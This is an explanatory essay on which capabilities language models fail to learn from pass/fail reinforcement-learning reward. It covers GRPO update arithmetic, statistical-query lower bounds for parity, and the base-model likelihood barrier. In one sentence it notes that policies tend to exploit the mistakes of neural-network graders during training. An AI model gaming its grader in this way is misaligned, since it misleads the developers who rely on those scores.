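# Which capabilities resist learning from outcome reward, and what that means for forecasting agent competence

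## What does a learner get from outcome reward?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and reward. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make well-graded behaviour more likely. These methods first became famous through game-playing programs. Since about 2024, developers of large language models have also used them heavily to turn models that predict text into models that solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out long tasks as agents.

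Much of this training relies on outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final result of an attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Outcome reward is easy to compute, since a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run software tests, and it leaves the system free to find methods that no human demonstrated. But it gives only one number for an entire attempt, which may run to tens of thousands of words. Training with this signal fails on some tasks that look simple, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (the parity problem) and playing the game of Nim perfectly. Knowing which tasks these are, and whether a language model's earlier training on text makes them learnable, would help in forecasting where AI agents will be strong and where they will be weak.

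### A model that learns mathematics

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical case. Engineers at DeepSeek started with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a large body of text but has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. They gave it problems with checkable answers, many of them mathematical, and had it write out its reasoning before a final answer. The written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and a complete attempt, including the answer, is called a rollout. The policy is the rule that generates rollouts. In this case it is a neural network that gives each possible next token a probability. Because the training program draws tokens at random according to those probabilities, the same problem can yield different rollouts.

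A program then compared the final answer with the known one. A second, equally weighted part of the reward went to rollouts that put their reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek did not use a process reward, which would have scored the intermediate reasoning steps as well as the result. It avoided using neural networks to grade either steps or outcomes because policies tend to exploit such graders' mistakes in large-scale training. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

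That score is the model's pass@1, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If the policy solves a given problem with probability p, all k rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k (*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, 2024). But p is usually unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that using a measured success rate in its place underestimates pass@k on average. A better estimate comes from drawing n rollouts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the probability that a random choice of k from the n includes a correct one. With one success in ten rollouts and k = 5, this method gives 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the naive one.

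Pass@k matters in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. Training depends on p, the model's success rate, on each individual problem. A model that always solves about one problem in six and never solves the others could average 15.6%, but it would learn nothing from outcome reward on any of them.

### The REINFORCE update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the ancestor of the methods that language-model developers now use. REINFORCE is a policy gradient method, which means that it raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed. For a problem x and a rollout y with reward r, it changes the network's weights θ by

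Δθ = η (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability the policy assigns to the rollout, and ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. The learning rate η sets the step size. The baseline b is a reference level for the reward, and it must not depend on the rollout being judged. Since the probability of a rollout is the product of its token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the same factor (r − b) multiplies every term. The update therefore reinforces a mistake when the final answer is right, and gives sound steps no credit when a single mistake makes the final answer wrong.

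Now set b = 0 and let r be 0 or 1. After a success the weights move so as to make that rollout more likely. After a failure r is 0, the whole product is 0, and the weights stay exactly where they were. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward, and with a 0/1 reward the expected reward is simply p. If s₊ stands for the average of ∇θ log πθ over successful rollouts, the average update is

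η · p · s₊

so the success rate multiplies everything the learner receives.

Penalising a failed rollout, with a reward of −1 or a baseline above zero, changes the weights to make that rollout less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability goes to all the other rollouts, and the penalty doesn't identify which of them are correct. When every rollout the policy can produce is a failure, the penalties' effects on the weights cancel on average, leaving only noise.

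### Learning from a group

DeepSeek used a descendant of REINFORCE called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for each problem, and GRPO replaces the factor (r − b) with an "advantage" that it computes inside the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

DeepSeek's groups had 16 rollouts. If one of the 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Failures now affect the update, but only if the group also contains a success. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the rewards produce no update. Scoring failures as −1, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua University training system *DAPO* (2025) does, doesn't help when all 16 fail, because subtracting the mean still leaves zero. DeepSeek's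 version of GRPO also includes a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the policy, but when every rollout fails, that penalty can only pull the policy back towards the copy.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, reduced this to an exact identity. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the first GRPO update from a fresh group with c correct rollouts is

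σ (s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(c(G − c)) / G

and s₋ is the average of ∇θ log πθ over the incorrect rollouts. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the update. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous. The difference in brackets supplies the direction, away from what the failures have in common and towards what the successes have in common.

Unanimous groups, which Bay and Yearick call silent, occur with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick calculated from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with 64 recorded Llama-3.1-8B rollouts each, that 44% of groups would be silent at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. They add that 11.2% of the problems would stay silent at any group size, because the model solved them either never or every time. Sixty-four rollouts are too few to establish this. A problem with a true success rate of one in a thousand would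 have no successes in 64 rollouts about 94% of the time, but more rollouts would eventually produce a signal.

*DAPO* discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and samples further problems until the batch is full. In its published sequence of improvements, this step raised the AIME score from 42 to 50. The gain comes from spending every update on problems that provide a learning signal, so the step doesn't help the model learn problems that the filter keeps discarding. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and gives hard problems more rollouts instead. It follows from a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) that collecting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, where p is the probability that a rollout succeeds.

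A model also learns slowly from a rare success. Like most methods of this kind, GRPO limits how far one round of updates can shift a probability. *DAPO* points out that with the common limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. At that rate, the token needs about 22 successful rounds to reach a probability of 0.5.

### How much a reward carries

If a solution takes ten steps and the policy gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, its success rate is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001. A group of 64 rollouts then contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%. With twenty such steps, the success rate drops to about one in a million, and only about one group in 15,600 contains a success. DeepSeek's whole run of about 5.3 million rollouts would have produced about five successes on problems that hard.

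A second measure comes from information theory. If the learner passes with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals one bit. At p = 0.001 it is only 0.011 bits, because failure is nearly certain and observing it provides almost no information.

| Success rate p | Chance of a success in 64 rollouts | Bits per reward | Average rollouts until both a success and a failure |
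|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.29 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0064% | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares these amounts with those in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each token of text supplies at most 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 by the end, whereas a pass/fail reward supplies at most one bit for a rollout of 10,000 to a million tokens. If the reward supplies so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to store it. An experiment in *LoRA Without Regret* is consistent with this. Thinking Machines froze an eight-billion-parameter model and trained only a three-million-parameter add-on, using about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. The reward therefore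 supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the result matched that of training the full network.

However, the bit count is a poor guide to how much a model will improve. It is only an upper limit, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself cautions, and some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of the information from pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, while the single bit of reward is entirely about that task. That would explain why a strong base model can improve markedly within ten training steps. The essay accepts that the base model must first succeed at a non-trivial rate. A few relevant bits can improve a model a lot when it is already close to a solution, but the bit count doesn't measure how close it is.

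### Three reasons a capability may not be learned

Training on outcome reward can fail to produce a capability because of the network, the sampling or the averaging, and each cause has a different remedy.

A representation failure means that no setting of the network's weights would carry out the task, so no reward can help. The designers must use a larger or different network, or let the existing one write out intermediate steps that are each simple enough for it to compute.

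In a sampling failure, suitable weights exist, but the policy never produces a correct rollout in as many attempts as the developers can run, so no group of rollouts provides a learning signal. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyzed a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each problem has a single correct response. The number of graded rollouts needed grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the base model's probability of giving that response. For a base model that does no better than chance, with V possible tokens at each of N positions, q is 1/V^N, so the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They proved that in the worst case no algorithm restricted to outcome reward can avoid this growth.

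A process reward that checks each token as it appears cuts the worst case to the order of N times V. In the twenty-step problem, for example, a learner that can check each step before going on needs two tries per step on average, or forty in all, while a learner that sees only the final result needs about a million complete attempts. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's synthetic experiment, the success rate on problems the base model had almost no chance of solving stayed at zero under outcome reward and rose under process reward. Their lower bounds describe the worst case, though. When problems share structure, practice on easy ones may raise the success rate on hard ones.

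A reward stuck at zero can also come from a faulty extractor, the code that reads the final answer out of the rollout. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, has a chapter on runs that start at zero reward and lists the extractor among the first things to check.

In an averaging failure, by contrast, successes are plentiful. If a policy answers yes-or-no questions by guessing, half its rollouts succeed and each reward carries a full bit. All 16 rollouts in a group get the same reward, and so provide no signal, only about three times in 100,000. In Bay and Yearick's identity, σ is at its maximum, but the difference s₊ − s₋ is the problem. If nothing systematic separates the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, the updates from different successes cancel, and the difference averages out to nearly zero. A single batch will still show some difference, but it is noise, and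 its direction changes in the next batch.

Parity is the standard example. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 12.8 million examples, most of which gave only the bits and the answer. The models' short answers stayed at chance, even though a shallow transformer can represent the function. When only two answers are possible, rewarding a guess reveals exactly as much as showing the correct answer, as these examples did, so there is no reason to expect that outcome reward on the same short answers would have done better. Enough extra rollouts can overcome a sampling failure, but in an averaging failure they mostly add more noise around an average that is almost zero, unless their number is astronomical.

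## Why is parity hard for methods that learn from averages?

In the parity problem, the learner receives strings of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone has secretly chosen a subset S of the n positions. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings.

With three bits, all of them relevant, there are only eight possible inputs. The table compares parity with the majority function, which is 1 when at least two of the bits are 1.

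| Bits | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

If the first bit is 1, the majority is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so that bit alone is a useful clue. The parity is 1 in two of the four, so the bit doesn't help predict it. Knowing a second bit doesn't help either. If the first two bits are 1 and 0, the parity is 1 when the last bit is 0, and 0 when the last bit is 1. For any S, someone who knows all but one of the relevant bits can still only guess the parity.

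Guesses about S have the same problem. Suppose S is {1, 2, 3} and the learner tries {1, 2}. Its predictions are wrong whenever bit 3 is 1, which is half the time, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. A guess with two of the three positions right does no better than a guess with none. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that accuracy gives the learner no hint about which of the positions it chose are correct, or how many, until the whole subset is correct.

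### A learner that sees only averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defines a learner that never receives individual examples. Instead, it submits statistical queries to an oracle, an imaginary go-between with access to the data. Each query consists of a function q and a tolerance τ. The function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each string and its label, and the oracle returns the average of those numbers over all examples, to within τ. (Kearns's own queries were yes-or-no properties, for which the average is a probability.) For example, a query might request how often bit 5 equals the label, with a tolerance of 0.01. If the true figure is 50%, the oracle may return anything from 49% to 51%.

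A statistical query (SQ) learner is efficient only if the number of queries and 1/τ both grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The limit on 1/τ prevents the learner from requesting averages so precise that they reveal details of individual examples.

Kearns was interested in learning when some labels are wrong. Random labelling errors shift an average by a predictable amount, so a learner can correct for them. Kearns proved that anything an efficient SQ learner can learn is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels, even when the noise rate is close to one half. Almost every class of functions that researchers then knew how to learn from examples was also learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity, for which Kearns proved that no efficient SQ learner exists.

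This matters for neural networks because gradient descent, the standard way of training them, also works from averages. It moves the weights in the direction that reduces the average error fastest, and that direction, the gradient, is itself an average over examples with one entry per weight. For squared error, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits it into two terms. If f(x) is the network's output for the string x, y is the label and E stands for the average over examples, then

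∇ E[(f(x) − y)²] = 2 E[f(x) ∇f(x)] − 2 E[y ∇f(x)]

The first term doesn't contain the labels, so it carries no information about S. Everything the gradient reveals about S is in the second term, where each entry is the average of the label times some function of the input. (An average policy gradient is a query of much the same kind.)

The tolerance corresponds to the error in real training, where a program estimates each average in the gradient from a limited batch of examples and rounds the result. Estimating an average to within τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples, or about 10,000 when τ is 0.01.

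### Counting the candidates

The lower bound is easiest to derive with +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, using −1 for a one. The parity of the subset S is then a product:

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, taken over the positions i in S

If we multiply the parities of two different subsets, S and T, each bit that belongs to both contributes xᵢ² = 1, so the result is the product of the bits that belong to exactly one. Because S and T differ, there is at least one such bit. It is +1 and −1 equally often, independently of the others, so the product averages to zero. Any two distinct parities therefore agree on exactly half of all strings and are uncorrelated.

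There are 2^n subsets, and so 2^n parity functions. They behave like perpendicular axes in a space of 2^n dimensions. Let g(x) be any function with values between −1 and 1, and write ĝ(S) = E[g(x) χ_S(x)] for its correlation with the parity of S. Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem in this space, gives

Σ ĝ(S)² = E[g(x)²] ≤ 1, summed over all subsets S

A single bounded function can correlate noticeably with only a few parities. The squares of its correlations with all the parities sum to at most 1, so if m of the correlations are at least τ in absolute value, then mτ² is at most 1, and m is at most 1/τ².

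Now suppose the hidden subset is T and the learner asks for the average of y · g(x). The true value is ĝ(T). If it is smaller than τ, the oracle may return zero, and the only thing the learner can conclude is that T isn't one of the at most 1/τ² subsets with a larger correlation. After Q such replies, at least 2^n − Q/τ² candidates remain. The learner must then commit itself to a predictor. The predictor is also a bounded function, so it can have a correlation of τ or more with at most 1/τ² of them. A learner that is certain to do even that well needs

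Q ≥ 2^n τ² − 1

For n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion candidate subsets. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query excludes at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs at least about 107,000 queries and may still end up with a predictor that is right 50.5% of the time. For n = 60 the minimum is about 115 trillion queries. Difficult subsets are common. With 30 bits, more than 99% of the candidates remain after a thousand uninformative replies.

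The derivation covered only queries that multiply the label by a function of the input, but other queries do no better. Because the label has just two values, any query splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part that is a correlation with it. The learner knows how the inputs are distributed here, so it can compute the first part without a query. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the short proof of this split, which is due to Bshouty and Feldman.

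Using larger batches to get more precise averages hardly reduces the total number of examples the learner needs. A smaller tolerance τ lowers the number of queries to about 2^n τ², but each query then takes about 1/τ² examples to answer. The product is about 2^n examples, whatever τ the learner chooses. Reyzin reports a theorem by Yang that makes this precise for a learner that gets its averages from random samples instead of from an oracle that may slightly distort its answers. The total number of examples must still grow in proportion to 2^n.

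### What the individual examples contain

A learner that may look at single examples can solve the same problem with almost no data. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S, and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknown c's, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose three examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. They give

c₁ + c₂ = 1

c₂ + c₃ = 1

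c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third leaves c₃ = 1. The second then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so S = {1, 3}. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations.

With 30 unknowns, the method needs 30 independent equations. Thirty random strings provide them about 29% of the time, and forty do so more than 99.9% of the time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) reports that, for n unknowns, n examples plus a margin of order log n are enough. About forty examples can therefore replace 107,000 averages, each of which might summarise 10,000 examples. Each label contains information about S only in combination with its own string, and averaging over many strings loses that pairing.

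A learning algorithm can be highly stable, so that its conclusion doesn't depend on a few individual examples, and still learn parity, provided that it can use the examples themselves rather than only averages of them. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that learns parities whatever the distribution of the inputs. If two people run it on separate samples but with the same internal random numbers, they get the same answer with high probability.

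It does need them to be clean. Gaussian elimination works by adding examples together, and errors accumulate in the sums. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½ (1 − 2η)^s

This formula comes from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of 15 of them is right 50.0015% of the time, barely better than guessing.

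Their algorithm collects far more examples than elimination needs, so that it can combine only a few at a time. For n = 30, it can divide the positions into three blocks of ten. It starts with 3,072 examples and groups those that agree on the last block. In each group it picks one example and adds it to all the others, which turns the last block into zeros. A second round does the same to the middle block. At least 1,024 strings are left, each the sum of four original examples, and there is roughly a 63% chance that one of them has a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. The label of that string indicates whether position 1 belongs to S, but it is right only 53% of the time. The algorithm can repeat the procedure with fresh examples and take a majority vote, then do the same for the other positions.

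The running time and the number of examples both grow as 2^O(n/log n), a little more slowly than the 2^n of trying every subset. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for noisy parity, and Noivirt and colleagues note the conjecture that it is hard enough to base cryptography on. Noisy parity thus seems to be hard for every learner, while clean parity is hard only for learners restricted to averages.

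Abbe and Sandon proved that full gradient descent fails on parities when exponentially small random noise disturbs its gradients. The useful part of the gradient is so small that almost any disturbance is larger. The same amount of noise in the labels would be negligible, and Gaussian elimination would still work.

### Small subsets and flat loss curves

So far S could have been any subset. If the learner knows that S contains only k positions, there are far fewer candidates. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 positions out of 30, so a learner could test each one with its own query, but there are about 155 million ways to choose 15. For a fixed k, the number of candidates grows roughly as n^k. The same counting argument applies, and Barak and colleagues state the result as a lower bound of order n^k on the number of queries divided by τ². A method that learns from averages can therefore learn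 a parity of two, three or four bits, but the number of queries or the precision required becomes prohibitive as k grows along with n.

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. They trained 15 network configurations on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With at least one step size, each combination reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. A few further setups, including a transformer, needed batches of 16 or more. On these small problems, the number of steps grew as a power of n proportional to k, much as the theory would suggest, although the networks had no built-in bias towards small subsets. The growth became steeper on larger problems.

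In almost all of the networks, the error stayed at chance for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the networks were not searching at random until they found the answer, although the sudden drop makes it look that way. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of their networks did in a million trials. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even with different data, so the starting point mattered more than luck during training. And if the search were random, a wider network would be running more searches in parallel, but extra width soon stopped making learning faster.

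A single artificial neuron that adds up its inputs, all with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise can't compute a parity. But its average gradient can still distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones. If k bits are relevant, the average gradient for each weight is a correlation between the majority function and a parity, which involves k − 1 bits for a relevant weight and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. When k is small, majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights get larger gradients. With 31 bits, of which 4 are relevant, the formula that Barak and colleagues use gives a gradient of about 0.0025 for each relevant weight and 0.0003 for each of the others.

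An average over 200 examples has a random error of about 0.05, which is much larger than both numbers. But over many steps the errors tend to cancel while the small pushes add up, so the relevant weights gradually grow larger than the others. The predictions don't improve until the difference is large, so the loss curve stays flat. Barak and colleagues could still track progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. They also proved that when a simplified network learns a parity of at least three relevant bits, it spends nearly all of the time needed to reach a correct solution at an error of 49% or more.

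A network may therefore be learning even while its curve is flat, but there is little reason to expect this for large subsets. With 16 relevant bits out of 31, the same formula gives gradients of about 0.000003, and telling an average that small from zero would take roughly 100 billion examples.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result about the shape of the loss function, the surface on which gradient descent tries to move downhill. The paper studies tree tensor networks, a mathematically simpler relative of neural networks that can also represent every parity. It proves that from any point that isn't optimal, there is a path to a lower one that never goes uphill. For these networks, this rules out the common explanation that training fails because it gets trapped in a hollow that isn't the lowest point.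 For parity, however, the surface around a half-learned solution gets exponentially flatter as the number of bits grows, so the downward slope is too slight for gradient descent to follow.

### What the theorem leaves open

A neural network can compute parity, but the right weights are hard to find. The parity of k bits depends only on how many of them are ones, so a network can add them up and apply a zigzag function to the total. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives a construction with one hidden layer of k + 1 units, each of which outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so 31 units are enough for 30 relevant bits.

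Abbe and Sandon generated pictures of a 13 × 13 grid, colouring each of the 169 squares black with probability one half, and trained a network with three hidden layers to report whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned to label all 1,000 training pictures correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. A thousand examples is several times what Gaussian elimination would need to solve for 169 unknowns, so the data were sufficient to identify the rule, but the network memorised the labels without finding it.

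The counting argument doesn't explain why the network failed in that experiment, because it applies to an unknown parity. It proves that some subsets are hard for any given SQ learner, but it can't prove that a specific subset is hard, since a learner could have that one built in. The grid task always used the parity of all 169 squares, so there were no other candidates to rule out.

A network that starts with random weights treats all input positions alike, so its chance of learning parity doesn't depend on which 15 of 30 bits are relevant. If it fails on average over all such subsets, it fails on each of them. This symmetry argument can't show that the network fails when all 30 bits are relevant, because there is only one such subset to average over.

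Shoshani and Shamir proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent fails on every individual parity with enough relevant bits, including the parity of the whole string. Their proof assumes random starting weights and a little random noise added at every step. The reason for the failure is again a tiny gradient. With random weights and k relevant bits, the average squared correlation between a hidden unit's on-off switch and the parity is less than 6 · exp(−k/4), so the gradient is exponentially small for nearly every setting of the weights. The noise outweighs the gradient, and the weights move almost at random. After training, the correlation between the network's output and the parity, which would be 1 for a perfect solution, stays below exp(−k/18) with high probability, unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponentially large.

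The result is also stronger than the SQ bound in that it holds for ordinary random noise, whereas the SQ bound relies on an oracle that can choose the least helpful errors. But the theorem's constants are very loose. With 1,000 input bits, 1,000 hidden units, noise of 0.01 and 1,000 training steps, it starts to apply at about 945 relevant bits, while training fails in practice with far fewer. The theorem also assumes a loss function that rewards the network in proportion to its correlation with the label, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

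SGD with a batch size of one is a more fundamental exception, because an update from a single example isn't an average and can in principle preserve everything in that example. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) designed a network whose starting weights, which don't depend on the target parity, make it behave like a general-purpose computer. Each SGD update enters one example into its memory. The network can then imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, and so it learns parities. The same paper proved that gradient descent on the full data, or on large enough batches, can't do this if its gradients contain a modest amount of noise.

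The boundary between these cases depends on batch size and rounding. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) analyzes SGD with each gradient entry rounded to a multiple of ρ. If the batch is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than an SQ learner. If the batch is smaller than 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitably designed model can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. For n = 30 bits and ρ = 0.001, the first condition requires batches well above 3.4 million examples, and the second requires batches below 125. What SGD can learn with batch sizes in between is an open question.

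The small-batch result offers little practical hope, because it requires starting weights engineered for the purpose. Nothing suggests that training from ordinary random weights would arrive at Gaussian elimination. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, batches of a single example did learn small parities, but took roughly as much computation as the SQ bound would predict. The small-batch result does show that no theorem can rule out learning parity with SGD in general without assumptions about the starting weights, the noise or the precision.

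The bound also assumes uniformly random inputs. Suppose instead that each bit, in ±1 notation, is independently +1 with probability 0.9, and that S contains three positions. The average of a bit is then 0.8. A relevant bit's correlation with the label is the average product of the other two relevant bits, or 0.8² = 0.64. For an irrelevant bit, it is the average product of four bits, or 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. A learner can therefore identify S by querying each bit's correlation with the label once. This change in the inputs is enough to make the same function easy to learn, as is training on written intermediate steps.

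## Does the same hardness apply when only final answers are rewarded?

The SQ bound concerns a learner that receives the correct label with every string. Under outcome reward, the learner answers first and is then told only whether it was right. With two possible answers, this also reveals the correct label. The difficulty depends on how the training algorithm uses that information, and a policy gradient turns it into the same kind of average that makes parity hard.

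### A policy gradient is a correlation

Let the two answers be +1 and −1, let f(x) be the correct answer to problem x, and let m(x) be the policy's average answer. A policy that answers +1 with probability 0.7 has m(x) = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Its chance of being right is (1 + f(x) m(x)) / 2, which is 0.7 if the correct answer is +1 and 0.3 if it is −1. Averaged over problems, the expected reward is therefore

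J = ½ + ½ E[f(x) m(x)]

The correct answers don't depend on the policy's weights, so the policy gradient is

∇J = ½ E[f(x) ∇m(x)]

Each entry of this gradient is a correlation between the target f and a function that depends only on the policy. In other words, it is a statistical query. If f is the parity of a hidden subset of n bits, Parseval's identity applies to every entry, and averaging over all 2^n subsets gives

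average of ‖∇J‖² = E‖∇m(x)‖² / (4 · 2^n)

This gradient is small compared with the noise. With a baseline of ½, each rollout moves the weights by half of ∇ log π (times the learning rate), forwards after a success and backwards after a failure. The average squared length of these moves is at least 2^n times the average squared length of the gradient. Averaging over B rollouts divides the squared noise by B, so for a typical subset the signal matches the noise only after about 2^n rollouts. For n = 30 that is 1.07 billion. If the learner knows that exactly 15 of the 30 bits are relevant, the number falls to 155 million, and if it knows that exactly three are, to 4,060.

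GRPO's group averages don't change this. If the correct answer to a problem switched from +1 to −1, the group's successes and failures would swap, so every advantage would change sign. So the average update from a fresh group is again a correlation between f(x) and something that doesn't depend on the hidden subset.

The policy doesn't have to answer immediately for the calculation to hold. Suppose it writes a chain of thought z before its answer. Its average answer is then an average over all the chains it might write:

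m(x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · [π(+1 | x, z) − π(−1 | x, z)]

This is still a number between −1 and 1, and it contains no information about the subset, because the grader looks only at the final answer. The formulas for J and ∇J stay the same, and the ratio between noise and signal is still 2^n, however long the chain is. Writing out steps may let a network compute a parity that it can't compute in one pass, but it doesn't help the policy find which bits to include. A policy that works out the parity of the wrong subset is right half the time, the same as one that guesses.

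This is a derivation from the definitions, not an experimental result. It assumes that the strings are uniformly random, that all subsets are equally likely, and that the reward depends only on the final answer. It also assumes that the updates are noisy averages, because an update from a single rollout, as in SGD with a batch size of one, could in principle preserve the whole example. The calculation no longer applies if the prompt or the starting weights contain a hint about the right subset, for example if the prompt names it or if pretraining has made the policy favour the right procedure.

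### The base model barrier

Most tasks that developers give to language models need more than a yes or no answer. A blind guess at N tokens, with V choices for each, succeeds with probability only V^−N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu isolate this difficulty with a simplified language model in which every success is useful.

In their model, the probability of each next token is proportional to exp(w · φ), where φ is a feature vector of norm at most 1 that describes the prompt and the text up to and including that token. Training adjusts the weight vector w but not φ. Their margin assumption is that some weight vector w* of norm 1 scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other at every position, as long as the earlier tokens are correct. Each successful rollout therefore moves the weights at least a little in the direction of w*, so successes reinforce each other instead of cancelling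 as they do in parity.

Parity can also satisfy the margin assumption, but γ is tiny if the features are the obvious ones. Suppose there is one feature for each of the 2^n subsets of the bits, scaled so that the feature vector has length 1. The margin γ is then 2 / 2^(n/2). The number of rollouts in the theorems grows as 1/γ², which is about 268 million for 30 bits, even though a guessing policy is right half the time.

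If the base model gives every correct response a probability of at least α, the number of graded rollouts needed to bring the expected error down to ε is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

The algorithm that achieves this tries its current policy once on each problem. If that fails, it draws more responses, half from the base model and half at random, until one is correct or it reaches a limit. It makes about 1/γ² mistakes in total and takes about 1/α tries to correct each one, while a problem it can already solve takes only one try. With α = ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives 20,000 rollouts. A simpler version with only one try per problem multiplies the two counts instead of adding them and needs about a million rollouts, but neither number depends on V^N.

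Base models are better at some problems than at others, so a single α is rarely a good description. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu replace it with the likelihood quantile. If problems are ranked by the probability the base model gives the correct response, from lowest to highest, the quantile at level ε is the probability a fraction ε of the way up the ranking. Suppose a base model gives the correct response a probability of 0.2 on 90% of problems and 10^−12 on the other 10%. For a target error of 15%, the likelihood quantile is 0.2, and finding a correct response takes about five tries. For a target error of 5%, it is 10^−12, and finding one takes about a trillion tries. Outcome reward quickly brings the error down to about 10%, where progress stops.

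The worst-case lower bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu shows that no reinforcement learning algorithm can get around this barrier in general, and better pretraining on the same data can't remove it either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, there are tasks on which every pretraining method leaves a fraction ε of problems with a success probability of V^−N or below, which is too low for outcome reward to be practical. With somewhat more examples, SGD with an adaptive learning rate, which falls when the gradient is large, reaches an error of about ε without any reinforcement learning.

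That conclusion is too pessimistic for real models. The lower bound assumes a base model whose success probability takes only two values, one high enough to learn from and one equal to that of blind guessing. A real base model also has many problems with success rates in between, such as one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and the theory's positive results predict steady gains on those. The theory also assumes frozen features, so it doesn't cover networks that learn new ones during training.

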